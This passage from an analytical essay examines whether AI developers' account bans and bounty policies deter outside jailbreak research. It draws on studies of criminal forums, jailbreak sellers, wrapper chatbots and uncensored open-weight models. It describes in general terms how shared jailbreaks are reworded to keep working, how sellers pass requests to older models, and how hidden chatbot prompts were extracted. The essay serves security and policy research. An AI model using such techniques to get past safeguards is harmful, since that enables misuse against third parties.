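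VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first reports to 12 October, when a user said that OpenAI had closed their four-year-old account after they tried to use the tool with Codex, its coding agent. On 23 October, a security researcher who posts on X as log4j reported being banned for "cyber abuse". The researcher had been studying the software of a Samsung television at home and said they had never used OpenAI's models to find or exploit vulnerabilities. The account held about $500 in credit.

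On 26 October the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni wrote on X that the blocks were mostly accidental, that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and that a fix was on the way. Eight days later log4j got the account back, after an 11-day ban. 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the email of 3 November in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account. By then the case had attracted a lot of attention online, and a user without that publicity might have waited longer. As of 10 November, OpenAI had not said how many accounts it had banned or whether the other users would get theirs back.

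*'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media, brought the story to a wider audience that day. It presented the bans as big technology companies protecting other big companies from their customers. Gogineni's explanation fits the evidence better, because OpenAI gave log4j's account back, which it would have had no reason to do if it were defending Samsung. Koebler also mentioned the closure of Decomp.wtf, a site that helped people reverse engineer games, but according to VPNLab.io, its owner closed it after fellow hobbyists objected, not because of an AI company. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported refusals but no bans.

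The episode is seriously limited as evidence for selective deterrence because these users were studying televisions with the help of a model, and none of the reports mentions anyone looking for flaws in the model itself. It shows that OpenAI's enforcement can mistake honest technical work for an attack, but it doesn't document any lost research on model vulnerabilities.

Enforcement could still discourage good-faith testing indirectly. Anyone who saw OpenAI ban a person for reading a television's code could reasonably expect harsher treatment for a jailbreak. Matt Brown, a security researcher who uses AI to analyse devices, complained that the large companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". When researchers can't predict what will get them banned, cautious ones will avoid even tests that might be allowed.

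An earlier case came closer to model testing. In 2024, according to Futurism, OpenAI emailed users of a new model that reasoned step by step before answering, accusing them of "attempting to circumvent safeguards". It warned that they could lose access to the model for further violations. Some recipients said they had only used the word "reasoning" in a prompt. Those people were at least asking about how the model worked, though they received warnings rather than bans.

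### The sceptical reply

A sceptic can argue that fear of enforcement has silenced few researchers. The 2024 article by Longpre and colleagues itself cites about twenty papers, nearly all from 2023, in which outside researchers found flaws in AI models, and several of the article's authors had written some of them. Researchers have also continued to publish jailbreak papers. If OpenAI's enforcement was "often lax", as the same article says, most researchers had little to fear.

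*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists, suggests that people who do this kind of work are hard to intimidate. Three-quarters of respondents had received threats over their work, and half had received a legal threat, but most did not retract or change what they had done.

However, the survey asked about threats to people who were already doing the work, and those most easily deterred may have left by then. Someone who has spent six months on a finding also has a strong reason to stand by it. Neither point applies to a doctoral student who is still choosing between two topics, one of which might get the laboratory's account closed.

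The growing number of papers also doesn't rule out deterrence. Suppose the number of people interested in jailbreaks tripled and bans scared off a quarter of them. The field would still publish more than twice as many papers, and nobody could tell from the total that any were missing. Much of the growth could also come from work on open-weight models, where no one can ban the researcher.

Lax enforcement is the better argument against a deterrent effect, because a rare penalty shouldn't deter many people who know how rare it is. But suspensions can be rare either because developers tolerate testing or because the rules scare people away from it. The evidence of lax enforcement also dates from 2024. Anthropic's bans for all reasons combined rose steeply in 2026, and a researcher who relied on the earlier reputation for leniency could be banned unexpectedly.

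Enforcement hasn't stopped outside research on AI models or come close to it, but it could still have a smaller effect. In ordinary software, where research also flourished, about a quarter of those surveyed in 2017 had dropped or changed a project out of fear.

### What would settle the matter

Developers already hold some of the missing data. They could publish how many accounts they suspend specifically for jailbreaking, how many of those users say they were doing research, how often appeals succeed and how long they take. If only a few dozen researchers a year lost their accounts and most got them back within days, it would be hard to argue that suspensions deter much research. Many suspensions of researchers and slow appeals would support Longpre and colleagues' complaint.

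Suspension figures don't include people who never began testing, so a survey would have to ask them why. The sample would need to include people who had the skills but didn't do the work, such as doctoral students in machine learning and applicants whom the access programmes turned down. The decoy questions from the 2017 survey would be useful here, because there are other strong explanations besides bans. Harrington and Vermeulen found that thorough testing is expensive, since researchers have to send a model the same kinds of prompt many times. A student who can't afford that may stay away without having considered bans.

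X began explicitly forbidding jailbreaking in January 2026. Researchers could also test whether enforcement deters testing by counting published attempts to break Grok before and after that date, then comparing the change with that for rival models whose rules stayed the same. A small effect would be easy to miss, because Grok's popularity may have changed over the same period and papers take months to appear.

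## Which flaws do researchers test less because of the rules?

Enforcement can change what researchers study without reducing how much they study. In the earlier worked example, a researcher who faced a 5% chance of a ban kept testing the closed model because the work was still worth $2,500 on average. But if spending the same months on an open-weight model would bring $4,000 with no account at risk, the researcher would do better to switch. Either choice produces one paper, so a count of papers would not show the deterrence.

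With that alternative, the researcher leaves the closed model once the chance of a ban exceeds 2%, rather than 10%. Lax enforcement is a good reason to doubt that bans silence many researchers, but even a small risk of a ban may lead them to test other models instead.

### Work on open-weight models

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues reported that most of the outside testing they knew of targeted Meta's Llama models or OpenAI's models. Testing Llama carried no risk of a ban, while OpenAI's models were capable, widely used and easy to connect to other software. So bans didn't drive everyone away from closed models, though this evidence is more than two years old.

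Many researchers would choose open-weight models even if developers never banned anyone. Rigorous work often requires the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, or the model as it was before safety training. A copy that doesn't change halfway through an experiment also helps. Longpre and colleagues note that closed models rarely offer any of these.

The switch matters because jailbreaks for Llama don't always work on ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't learn about all of its own flaws from research on Llama. Hosted models often have classifiers that downloaded ones lack, and an attacker who practises on the hosted service can also learn how those classifiers fail. Even researchers who test hosted models often can't tell which safeguard stopped a request.

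Researchers often assume that their findings apply to other models without checking. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of 72 papers on the security of language models, found this problem in 34 of them. It was clear in 14 and less severe or less certain in the rest. The review specifically calls generalizing from small open models to large commercial ones a methodological mistake. The jailbreaks in those papers may well work on commercial models, but the papers don't contain enough evidence to establish that. Developers can try the published methods on their own models with fairly little effort, so research on open-weight models still helps defenders.

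### Milder requests and safer formats

Researchers who stay with a closed model can reduce the risk by making less alarming requests. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers might investigate benign prompts instead of dangerous ones, and text instead of images or tool use (where a model operates other software). They give these as examples of a bad incentive and don't count how often researchers make such choices.

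Milder requests protect a researcher's account only if the developer is less likely to notice them or punishes them less. If researchers lose their accounts for any jailbreak attempt, they might as well ask for something dangerous, as in Stigler's example of the thief. But developers probably monitor more closely for requests for nerve agents than for requests for insults, so researchers plausibly do have an incentive to keep their requests mild.

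Testing whether a model will write an insult may be a poor substitute for testing whether it will help make a nerve agent. Both requests can reveal whether the model's refusal training has failed, but developers often add extra classifiers for the most dangerous subjects. A technique that produces insults may not get past those classifiers, and a researcher who never asks about weapons won't find one that does.

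Testing image generators also raises legal worries. Tim Boucher, an independent researcher, describes finding a reproducible flaw that made a major image generator produce non-consensual nude images. He writes that American copyright law's rules on breaking technical locks give people like him too little protection and have a "real chilling effect" on such work. He found the flaw anyway, so his account is better evidence that researchers worry about reporting flaws than that they avoid looking for them.

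The concern about tool use is probably outdated. Developers now pay outsiders to attack models that browse the web and act on a user's behalf, which should offset some of the fear of being banned for such testing.

### Images that are illegal to make

Criminal law prevents the most direct test of a model's safeguards against child sexual abuse imagery, which is to ask for an image and see whether the model produces it. In the United States, intentionally generating such an image is a crime even if the purpose is to test a safeguard. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes what hotlines, police and developers may do. Hotlines that receive reports of abuse may hold the images but may not test whether a model can generate them. Police may run that test but can lack the money or technical skill. Developers may not generate the images, and they report either testing stand-ins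 for them or avoiding the subject.

A stand-in, or proxy, is a harmless task that resembles the forbidden one. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography might combine the two. To test whether a model could combine ideas it had only seen separately, Kale and colleagues trained image models on pictures of people with blonde hair and, separately, of people wearing glasses. The models could then generate blondes in glasses without having seen one. In related work they cite, a model could still depict children wearing glasses after researchers removed 94% of the pictures of children from its training data.

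These experiments give good reason to doubt that cleaning the training data will be enough, but they can't establish whether a particular commercial model will produce abuse imagery. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) warn in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that a model may represent the illegal material differently from the proxy, and that offenders may customise models in ways the proxy doesn't imitate. A safeguard could therefore do well in every lawful test and still fail against an offender.

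Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher on technology law, as saying that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" and know that their adversaries don't. This is an almost pure case of selective deterrence, but it comes from criminal law, so a researcher could go to prison even if the developer had promised never to ban or sue them. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own law on possessing such material, but testers there still have to obey stricter federal law.

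Britain has started to make an exception. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), ministers can let chosen organisations possess image generators built for abuse to test what the generators can do. This legal defence also extends to extreme pornography and to intimate images made without the subject's consent, according to the government's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025). In November 2026, Mai and colleagues wrote that the defence was not yet in operation and that they had found no American equivalent.

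Few people in this field want to let everyone test. Kale and colleagues call the restrictions "ethical and necessary", since the images can depict real victims and viewing them can traumatise the tester. Many researchers would stay away even if the law allowed the work. Offenders often customise open-weight models on their own computers, so a jailbreak for a hosted model may not be their main need.

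The law is looser for images of adults. Creating an intimate image of someone without their consent is now a crime in England and Wales, while American federal law forbids distributing such images but not creating them. Researchers have tested this kind of misuse directly. In an audit cited by Mai and colleagues, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng asked 155 face-swapping services to put faces on nude images, and about 70% did.

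Reporting such a flaw is also awkward because the evidence may itself be illegal to possess or send. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre et al.) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and found only one form with guidance on child abuse material. Google separately directs researchers to a channel for illegal content.

### Which flaws developers ask to hear about

Developers also influence what outsiders study by deciding which reports they will accept and pay for. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. They found the vendors in product lists that Gartner, a market research company, compiles for corporate buyers. They searched the vendors' websites, bug bounty platforms and the wider web for any way to report a flaw.

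They found no public reporting channel at 96 vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. These figures make the industry look less receptive to jailbreak reports than it is, because the sample includes many companies that sell data-science software and have no chatbot to jailbreak. Among companies that build the underlying models, only 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI flaws.

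Piao and colleagues then recorded which flaws each policy accepted, and some of the counts are below. Prompt injection means planting instructions in something a model reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. Model extraction means copying a model by studying its answers. A hallucination is a falsehood that the model presents as fact.

| Flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it |
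|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to accept reports of flaws that threaten their customers' data or their own intellectual property. But only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaking, so the result would change noticeably if one large developer changed its policy. Piao and colleagues also couldn't see the scope of private bounties, which sometimes cover jailbreaks that the public programmes exclude.

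Excluding a flaw from a bounty is not the same as banning people who look for it, but it can add to the deterrent because a promise not to sue often covers only research within the programme's scope. Among policies that mentioned AI flaws, 67% contained such a promise, compared with 18% of the others. A researcher who reads a policy carefully may conclude that reporting a prompt injection would get them money and legal protection, but that reporting a jailbreak would get them neither and might get their account banned.

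### Are there good reasons to exclude jailbreaks?

Google told researchers that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". Judging a flaw by whether it affects other users makes sense in ordinary security, where tricking your own copy of a program rarely hurts anyone else. That standard works badly for a model that can help with a cyberattack, because the victim is outside the conversation. The members of Storm-2139 generated images in their own sessions, and the people harmed were the celebrities shown in those images.

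Five vendors excluded some AI flaws because the results couldn't be reproduced reliably. Reproducing results is difficult when a system's output is partly random, but a developer can set a threshold for how often an attack must work. The public bounty for safety flaws that OpenAI (2026) launched in March accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent if they work at least half the time. If anything, the threshold for jailbreaks should be lower. Someone attacking a stranger's agent may get only one chance, whereas someone jailbreaking a model can keep trying until it answers.

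The argument that jailbreaks can't be fixed is stronger. OpenAI had said that such problems "cannot be fixed directly", and Google had said that fully preventing jailbreaks may be impossible. A bounty that paid for every jailbreak might bring in thousands of variations on a weakness the company already knew about. But a developer can use a report without fixing the underlying weakness, such as by training a classifier to recognise the technique or watching for accounts that use it. OpenAI runs private bounties for jailbreaks that produce dangerous biological information, so it seems to agree in the most serious cases.

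Developers also have good reason to ignore jailbreaks that enable nothing new. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already made possible, such as getting an answer that was available online. Anthropic's grading scale reflects the same reasoning. This justifies rejecting trivial jailbreaks, but not excluding all jailbreaks.

### What has changed since August 2025

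Google launched a separate AI bounty in October 2025, after Piao and colleagues stopped following policy changes that August. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the program excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and "alignment issues" when they concern what the model says. Google asks people to report those through the product, without payment. It pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data. Whether an attack qualifies depends on whether it affects another user or Google, which explains why Longpre and colleagues could find that Google accepted three of its four categories of prompt attack.

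OpenAI's March 2026 programme has a similar boundary. It covers hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information and methods of evading OpenAI's bans. Jailbreaks are outside the public programme, though OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and it can take a specific step to fix them. By contrast, Anthropic's HackerOne programme accepts cyber jailbreaks.

The largest developers now welcome more kinds of AI research than they used to, but the money Google and OpenAI publicly offer mostly goes to flaws that resemble traditional security problems. Researchers could move towards those flaws for the money, even if nobody feared a ban.

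### Research and real incidents

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving vendors in their sample, and with papers from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, and misinformation another 15%. Together, these content problems were the largest group of incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about them.

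More than half of the conference papers concerned technical attacks on models, such as extracting a model, poisoning its training data or altering an input slightly to fool it. But model theft and altered inputs accounted for under 10% of the incidents.

The rules probably explain little of this mismatch. Nobody risks a ban by asking a chatbot about history and checking the answer, yet the security conferences published little on misinformation. In 2006, long before chatbots had usage policies, computer scientists were already asking whether machine learning could be secure. They seem to have kept working on problems they already knew how to study.

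Both sides of the comparison are also biased. The incident database relies heavily on news reports, so it will include embarrassing chatbot answers and miss thefts that nobody noticed. Security conferences tend to select papers on technical attacks, while researchers who study discrimination often publish elsewhere.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Fear of bans is one of several reasons researchers might prefer open-weight models or mild requests. Testing a hosted model thoroughly can be expensive. Responses to mild requests are often easier to assess, because anyone can recognise an insult, but it takes an expert to judge whether instructions for a weapon would work. A university ethics board may also object to a study that produces dangerous instructions, wherever the model runs.

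Reproducibility matters too, especially for people who compare many models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test of how well models resist jailbreaks, requires reproducible results. This favours a fixed model and fixed attacks over improvised conversations in which an attacker might find something new. But 53 of the 72 papers reviewed in *Chasing Shadows* described their models too vaguely for anyone else to identify them exactly, so reproducibility may not have been the main reason for choosing those models.

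These causes should leave different traces in the research:

| Cause | Moves work to open-weight models? | Encourages mild requests even there? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of bans | Yes | No |
| Need for reproducible results | Yes | No |
| Cost of using a hosted model | Sometimes | No |
| Difficulty of marking answers | No | Yes |
| Ethics review | No | Yes |
| Criminal law | No | Yes |

The most useful comparison would be between the requests that the same researchers send to open-weight and hosted models. If they ask Llama for dangerous instructions but ask ChatGPT only for insults, fear of a ban is a likely cause. If they ask both only for insults, lifting the bans wouldn't change much about what they test. Counting papers that use open-weight models can't separate fear of bans from the need for reproducible results, because both lead researchers to use those models.

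Enforcement probably has even less to do with which languages researchers neglect. A jailbreak attempt in Zulu shouldn't put an account at more risk than the same attempt in English, and may put it at less if the developer monitors Zulu less well. If few tests are done in Zulu, the more likely reason is that few researchers speak it.

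## What do criminal forums and jailbreak sellers know?

If fear of a ban keeps researchers from finding a flaw, attackers gain an advantage only if they find it themselves. Few attackers explain what they know, but many talk and trade on forums, where researchers have been collecting jailbreaks since soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

### The first jailbreaks, shared in the open

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks.

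Most people sharing jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. Only 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the busiest account shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days.

Shen and colleagues tested 55 of the more popular jailbreaks on six models, using questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's policy restricted. The average jailbreak got GPT-3.5 to answer 69% of the time, and the best one nearly always worked. The jailbreaks made less difference than these rates suggest, because the restricted areas included legal advice and political campaigning, where the models often answered without any jailbreak.

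Five jailbreak prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. It may not have worked on the public ChatGPT for all that time, because the tests used model versions that OpenAI had frozen in March 2023. On the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, 71% of the jailbreaks worked less than 10% of the time.

OpenAI had evidently learnt about many of these prompts, but it hadn't fixed the weakness behind them. Changing a tenth of the words in the most effective jailbreaks raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. Someone who had followed the forums and could reword a prompt could therefore still get past the safeguard without any secret knowledge.

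A few Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts on public sites, where developers might notice them. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, but on average, jailbreaks reached the prompt-sharing websites only 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord.

Those 142 days are the closest in this early data to an attacker-only window, a period when only attackers know about a flaw. But the researchers found the Discord groups through a public directory and joined them, so OpenAI's staff could have done the same. OpenAI could also see the prompts whenever anyone used them on ChatGPT.

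### What the first sellers delivered

People soon began charging for this kind of help. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums up to October 2023. They found 25 listings for 14 services that used language models to write malicious software, fraudulent emails or scam websites. They also found 198 free chatbots with similar abilities on Poe and FlowGPT, ordinary websites where users can build and share chatbots.

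The researchers then tried to obtain the services. The table shows the advertised price of ten of them and what the researchers received. The last column shows how often answers to requests for malicious code contained code that would compile, meaning a computer could turn it into a program.

| Service | Advertised price | What the researchers received | Answers with code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
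| BLACKHATGPT | $199 a month | Nothing, after paying | – |
| WormGPT | €109 a month | Nothing, after paying | – |
| FraudGPT | €90 a month | Nothing, after paying | – |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | 22% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | 5% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | 67% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | An older OpenAI model | 52% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | An older OpenAI model | 57% |
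| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | An older OpenAI model | 65% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | An open-weight model | 21% |

Buyers could tell almost nothing about a service's quality from its price. DarkGPT cost less than a dollar and performed about as well as the best service, while the most expensive service took payment and delivered nothing.

WormGPT was the most famous of these products, and its sellers received $28,325 in cryptocurrency between July and September 2023. Lin and colleagues paid for it but never got access, and other buyers complained on forums of the same thing. The payments are good evidence only that people wanted a jailbroken chatbot, though news reports about criminal AI often treat such sales as a sign of what criminals can do.

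Compiling also doesn't mean that the code works. When the researchers asked nine services for code to exploit two known flaws in an open-source program, they got 50 pieces of code, of which 22 compiled and none worked. This was mostly because the models of 2023 weren't good at writing exploits, and a jailbreak can't make a model more capable.

Some sellers had no jailbreak. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT passed their customers' requests to older OpenAI models that rarely refused anything. OpenAI retired those models in January 2024, and both services stopped working, as did DarkGPT. OpenAI knew how its older models behaved, so these sellers were making money from a known weakness.

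The jailbreak prompts themselves weren't well hidden either. Lin and colleagues collected 182 of them. Most were visible to anyone on the free chatbots' pages, and the researchers recovered nearly all the concealed ones with an existing technique for making a chatbot reveal its instructions. The prompts covered the same themes as 744 already public ones, and the one behind EscapeGPT closely resembled a prompt on a well-known jailbreak website.

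The researchers reported the malicious chatbots to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe in November, but 86% of those on FlowGPT and 70% of those on Poe were still available the following March.

### Forums from 2024 to 2026

The fullest account of what happened next is a study by Hughes and colleagues, who used a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads that mentioned AI, dating from November 2022 to 10 December 2025, and read 3,203 of them. They chose some at random and some to cover a range of topics, and used a language model to pick the rest, which seemed to be about AI-assisted coding. One researcher also looked through more than 20,000 other discussions.

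Choosing threads in several ways was important. The language model picked longer and more interesting threads, but relying on those alone would have made coding with AI look far more common among criminals than it was.

Until late 2024, sellers regularly advertised chatbots that they said they had jailbroken or retrained for crime. Forum members asked for free access and speculated excitedly about the future of hacking, but hardly anyone described using these products successfully. One heavily publicised chatbot soon closed. In 2024, people claiming to be its developers complained about the press coverage and wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They added that anyone could get the same results or better with a well-known jailbreak.

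The sellers may have been playing down the product to avoid police attention. But sellers rarely volunteer that their product is worthless, and their admission matches what buyers were saying.

After late 2024, forum users began to complain that jailbreaks for the mainstream models were increasingly hard to get and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many said that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was easier to jailbreak than the American ones. Others went back to established jailbreaks for open-weight models, which keep working because nobody can update a copy on someone else's computer, but the models they could run at home were slower and much less capable.

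Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read another 575. People still wanted jailbreaks in 2026, but the methods had become more elaborate. That spring, a user posted one that needed several pieces of software and models from two companies. The user's claim that it worked for most requests is not a test result.

Evidence like this led Hughes and colleagues to their encouraging view of safeguards. They are generally critical of AI companies and seem a little surprised by their finding, which makes it more believable. They also say safeguards can't stop a motivated attacker.

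Jailbreaks on forums may also have stopped lasting because they were shared. Once someone posts a jailbreak, many people try it, the developer sees a burst of similar requests, and the method stops working. A jailbreak that one careful person uses a few times a week might last for months, so the figure of a few days to a week, which applies to shared jailbreaks, probably understates how long a private one would last.

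Prices could provide a better measure. In 2023 one forum seller charged $1 for each fake nude image of a real woman, and Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what such services charge. If safeguards are getting harder to beat, the price should rise. It would also rise if demand grew, so researchers would also have to track how many images people were buying.

### Forums that vet their members

Anyone could join the forums in that study, and the more skilled criminals may prefer ones that are harder to join. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025, including XSS, Exploit and RAMP, which admit people by invitation or after vetting. Flare Systems, which sells intelligence about cybercrime, provided the data and employs Paquette.

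The participants were more skilled. Dupont and colleagues rated the technical level as high in 32% of the threads and low in 40%. Jailbreaking was a common subject, but most of the advice was general principles and ready-made prompts, much like those people had posted on Reddit two years earlier.

In May 2025, a user on the forum Exploit offered to pay for a Claude jailbreak. Another member replied that Claude was difficult and that its developers had recently been offering $15,000 to $20,000 for one. If working Claude jailbreaks had been common on the forum, somebody would presumably have sold the user one. But a member who had one might have kept quiet after reading how much the developers were offering.

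Forum members also read the academic literature. In July 2025 a user of the forum XSS linked to a research paper from the previous month that described a new way to jailbreak models. Others also shared papers and discussed whether the methods would be useful for crime. In these cases the criminals learned the methods from researchers.

This complicates the case for selective deterrence. If many attackers depend on published research, a ban that stops a researcher from finding a jailbreak also stops those attackers from reading about it. Both sides then know less, unless some attackers can find the flaw themselves, which most forum users seem unable to do. Hughes and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the criminal underground rarely discovers new kinds of vulnerability and mostly adapts what academics, security companies and governments have found.

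### Models with no safeguards to break

An attacker who can get what they want from an open-weight model doesn't need to know any flaws in a hosted one. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for models without working safeguards. They examined the records of 17,104 models and identified 11,598 as uncensored, meaning they would produce harmful content without a jailbreak. They tested a random sample of 84 of these and found that all 84 were uncensored.

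Twenty-five of the models had more than a million downloads each. Most of the people who downloaded them surely weren't criminals. Mistral-7B-v0.1 was the most popular, with over 19 million downloads. It is a general-purpose model that its makers released without any moderation, and other developers build on it.

The better evidence of criminal use comes from 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. Experienced users were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, and giving them the scripts to do it. The usual purposes were erotic role-play, writing malicious code and getting help with hacking.

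Defenders can find the same models on the same website. People's use of these models suggests that the safeguards on hosted models matter, since users wouldn't put up with a worse model if they could easily misuse a better one. But some people rejected the worse models. In the threads that Dupont and colleagues read, one XSS member told the others to stop recommending models run at home because they would never come close to the commercial ones. Of the 61 threads that discussed legal AI products, 32 mentioned ChatGPT and only 6 mentioned Llama.

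Forum users also liked open-weight models for their privacy, since no company could see what they were asking. An attacker who worries about being seen may avoid hosted models even when they know a working jailbreak, because using it would leave a record.

### Is the jailbreak trade growing?

Security companies describe a busier market than the academics do. Their investigators inside criminal forums see things that others miss, but the companies also sell protection against the threats they describe. Dupont and colleagues complain that the industry has long frightened customers into buying things they don't need.

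*Weaponized AI* (2026), a report by one of these companies, Group-IB, gives typical prices of about $30 for a set of jailbreak instructions and $30 to $200 a month for a subscription to a chatbot without safeguards. The report counts at least three active sellers of such chatbots and estimates that they have more than 1,000 customers in total.

The same report says that by the end of September 2025, the year's posts offering or containing jailbreaks had "almost equaled" the total for 2024. At that pace, the full-year total would have been up to a third higher than in 2024. On a web page about detecting jailbreaks, however, Group-IB says it had tracked 251 listings by that date, almost twice as many as in all of 2024.

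Those two statements can't both be right, and the report's figures support the milder one. In the report, 251 is the number of posts about OpenAI's models since January 2021, and it may include duplicates. The report's quarterly counts, which cover dark-web forums and Telegram, total just over 200 posts from January 2024 through September 2025. The web page ends with an advertisement for Group-IB's testing service.

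Even the larger number is tiny compared with the volume of posts on criminal forums. Dupont and colleagues mention that in November 2025 Flare was collecting about 150,000 posts a day from 170 of these forums. A few hundred posts about jailbreaks over several years could still matter if each sold a powerful method to many people, but the count is not evidence that they did.

An advertisement also doesn't prove that a product works. Group-IB shows an advertisement on Exploit for BRUTUS, a service offering reusable jailbreaks for several models, but this is evidence only that someone wanted to sell the service. Its investigators did confirm that Nytheon AI, a chatbot on sale through Telegram in April 2025, worked and had no restrictions. Its sellers say Nytheon combines open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama, so customers were apparently paying someone else to set up and run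 models they could have downloaded for free.

Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* also describes many criminal chatbots as wrappers, which pass the customer's request to a mainstream model along with a jailbreak prompt. Buyers argued about quality and worried that the sellers were recording what they typed. ReliaQuest, another security company, finds that the underground market is mostly about access to models, not innovation, because building a good criminal AI tool is expensive and difficult. This finding deserves more weight than the usual warnings because a company that sells security has little to gain from reporting it.

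Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* reports that by the end of 2025 the market had consolidated around services that sell a continuing supply of jailbreaks. One would expect this if jailbreaks had become scarce and short-lived, as forum users complained. Customers have more reason to pay for replacements when a prompt stops working after a week than when it works for eight months.

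It isn't clear how much of this activity ends in crime. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, found that people mostly talked about AI when discussing tools and abilities. It recorded only eight AI-related events at the stages where fraudsters carry out a fraud and take the money.

### Did sellers have anything that developers didn't know about?

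None of these studies documents a jailbreak that was on sale while the developer was unaware of it, but identifying one would require the developer's internal records. The researchers didn't have those records and could only compare the sellers' prompts with public ones, which were very similar.

Group-IB's web page describes the most suggestive case. A seller on Exploit offered a jailbreak template in October, and by December the template was in public rule sets that companies use to filter suspicious prompts. A few weeks later, the seller released a new version with new methods.

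For up to about two months, then, the seller's customers may have had a method that those public filters missed, and the new version may have given them another such period. That would give attackers a real but brief advantage. The models' developers may have noticed the template much sooner, once customers began using it. This is also a single story from a company that sells early warning of new jailbreaks, and the company gives no details about which models the template worked on.

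If the story is typical, sellers' advantage comes from speed. The seller only had to change the template faster than defenders updated their filters, and didn't need to know about a deep flaw that nobody else had found. Lifting bans on researchers might help defenders keep up if the researchers reported new versions quickly, but a developer could also buy the template from the seller.

### What the forums leave out

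People with the most valuable knowledge have the least reason to post it. Dupont and colleagues warn that forum members may share common knowledge but keep their best methods to themselves, to protect their income and avoid the police. State hackers have no need to advertise, and criminal groups with skilled staff can share jailbreaks internally. Some of the open discussion may also have moved to Telegram, Discord or YouTube.

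Some of the posts about jailbreaks may come from defenders, because police and security companies keep undercover accounts on these forums and have to join conversations to look convincing. Sellers know about these accounts. The seller of a chatbot called DarkBERT became suspicious when Lin and colleagues asked about its performance, and refused to deal with them.

Many other sellers are lying. Hughes and colleagues saw a clear rise in scams during 2026, mostly by people pretending to resell access to Claude. The studies also have gaps. Dupont and colleagues left out threads about pornography and intimate images made without consent, although making this material is one of the most common misuses of AI and a reason some people want a jailbreak.

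Hughes and colleagues have a good reply to the worry that criminals may be hiding what they know. Forum members gain status by showing off, and in the past, useful criminal methods have eventually become products or tutorials. If criminals had found something that transformed their business, there should be a market for it by now.

That argument works well for most criminal tools, but less well for jailbreaks. A jailbreak might stop working if a thousand people bought it, while a program that sends spam wouldn't. Someone with a good jailbreak would do better to use it privately or sell it to a few buyers for a lot of money. If a developer would pay $15,000 for a jailbreak, as the Exploit member believed, nobody who understood its value would sell it in a $30 guide.

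The forums give a fairly good picture of ordinary criminals, who mostly seem to use what defenders already know. Forum evidence doesn't rule out a small number of attackers who know much more. To learn more about the sellers, at least, researchers could buy jailbreaks as soon as they go on sale and ask the models' developers whether they had seen them before. The researchers would probably lose some of the money, as Lin and colleagues did.

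## How can one work out who finds a flaw first?

One can't tell from criminal forums how many good jailbreaks a few careful attackers are keeping to themselves. But if the search for a flaw is modeled as a race, one can work out what enforcement would have to do for those attackers to find it first.

### A race between two groups

Defenders find a given flaw in an AI model at a rate of d per year, and attackers find it at a rate of a per year. At a rate of 0.5, a group would take two years on average to find the flaw, though it might find it in the first week or still be looking after five years.

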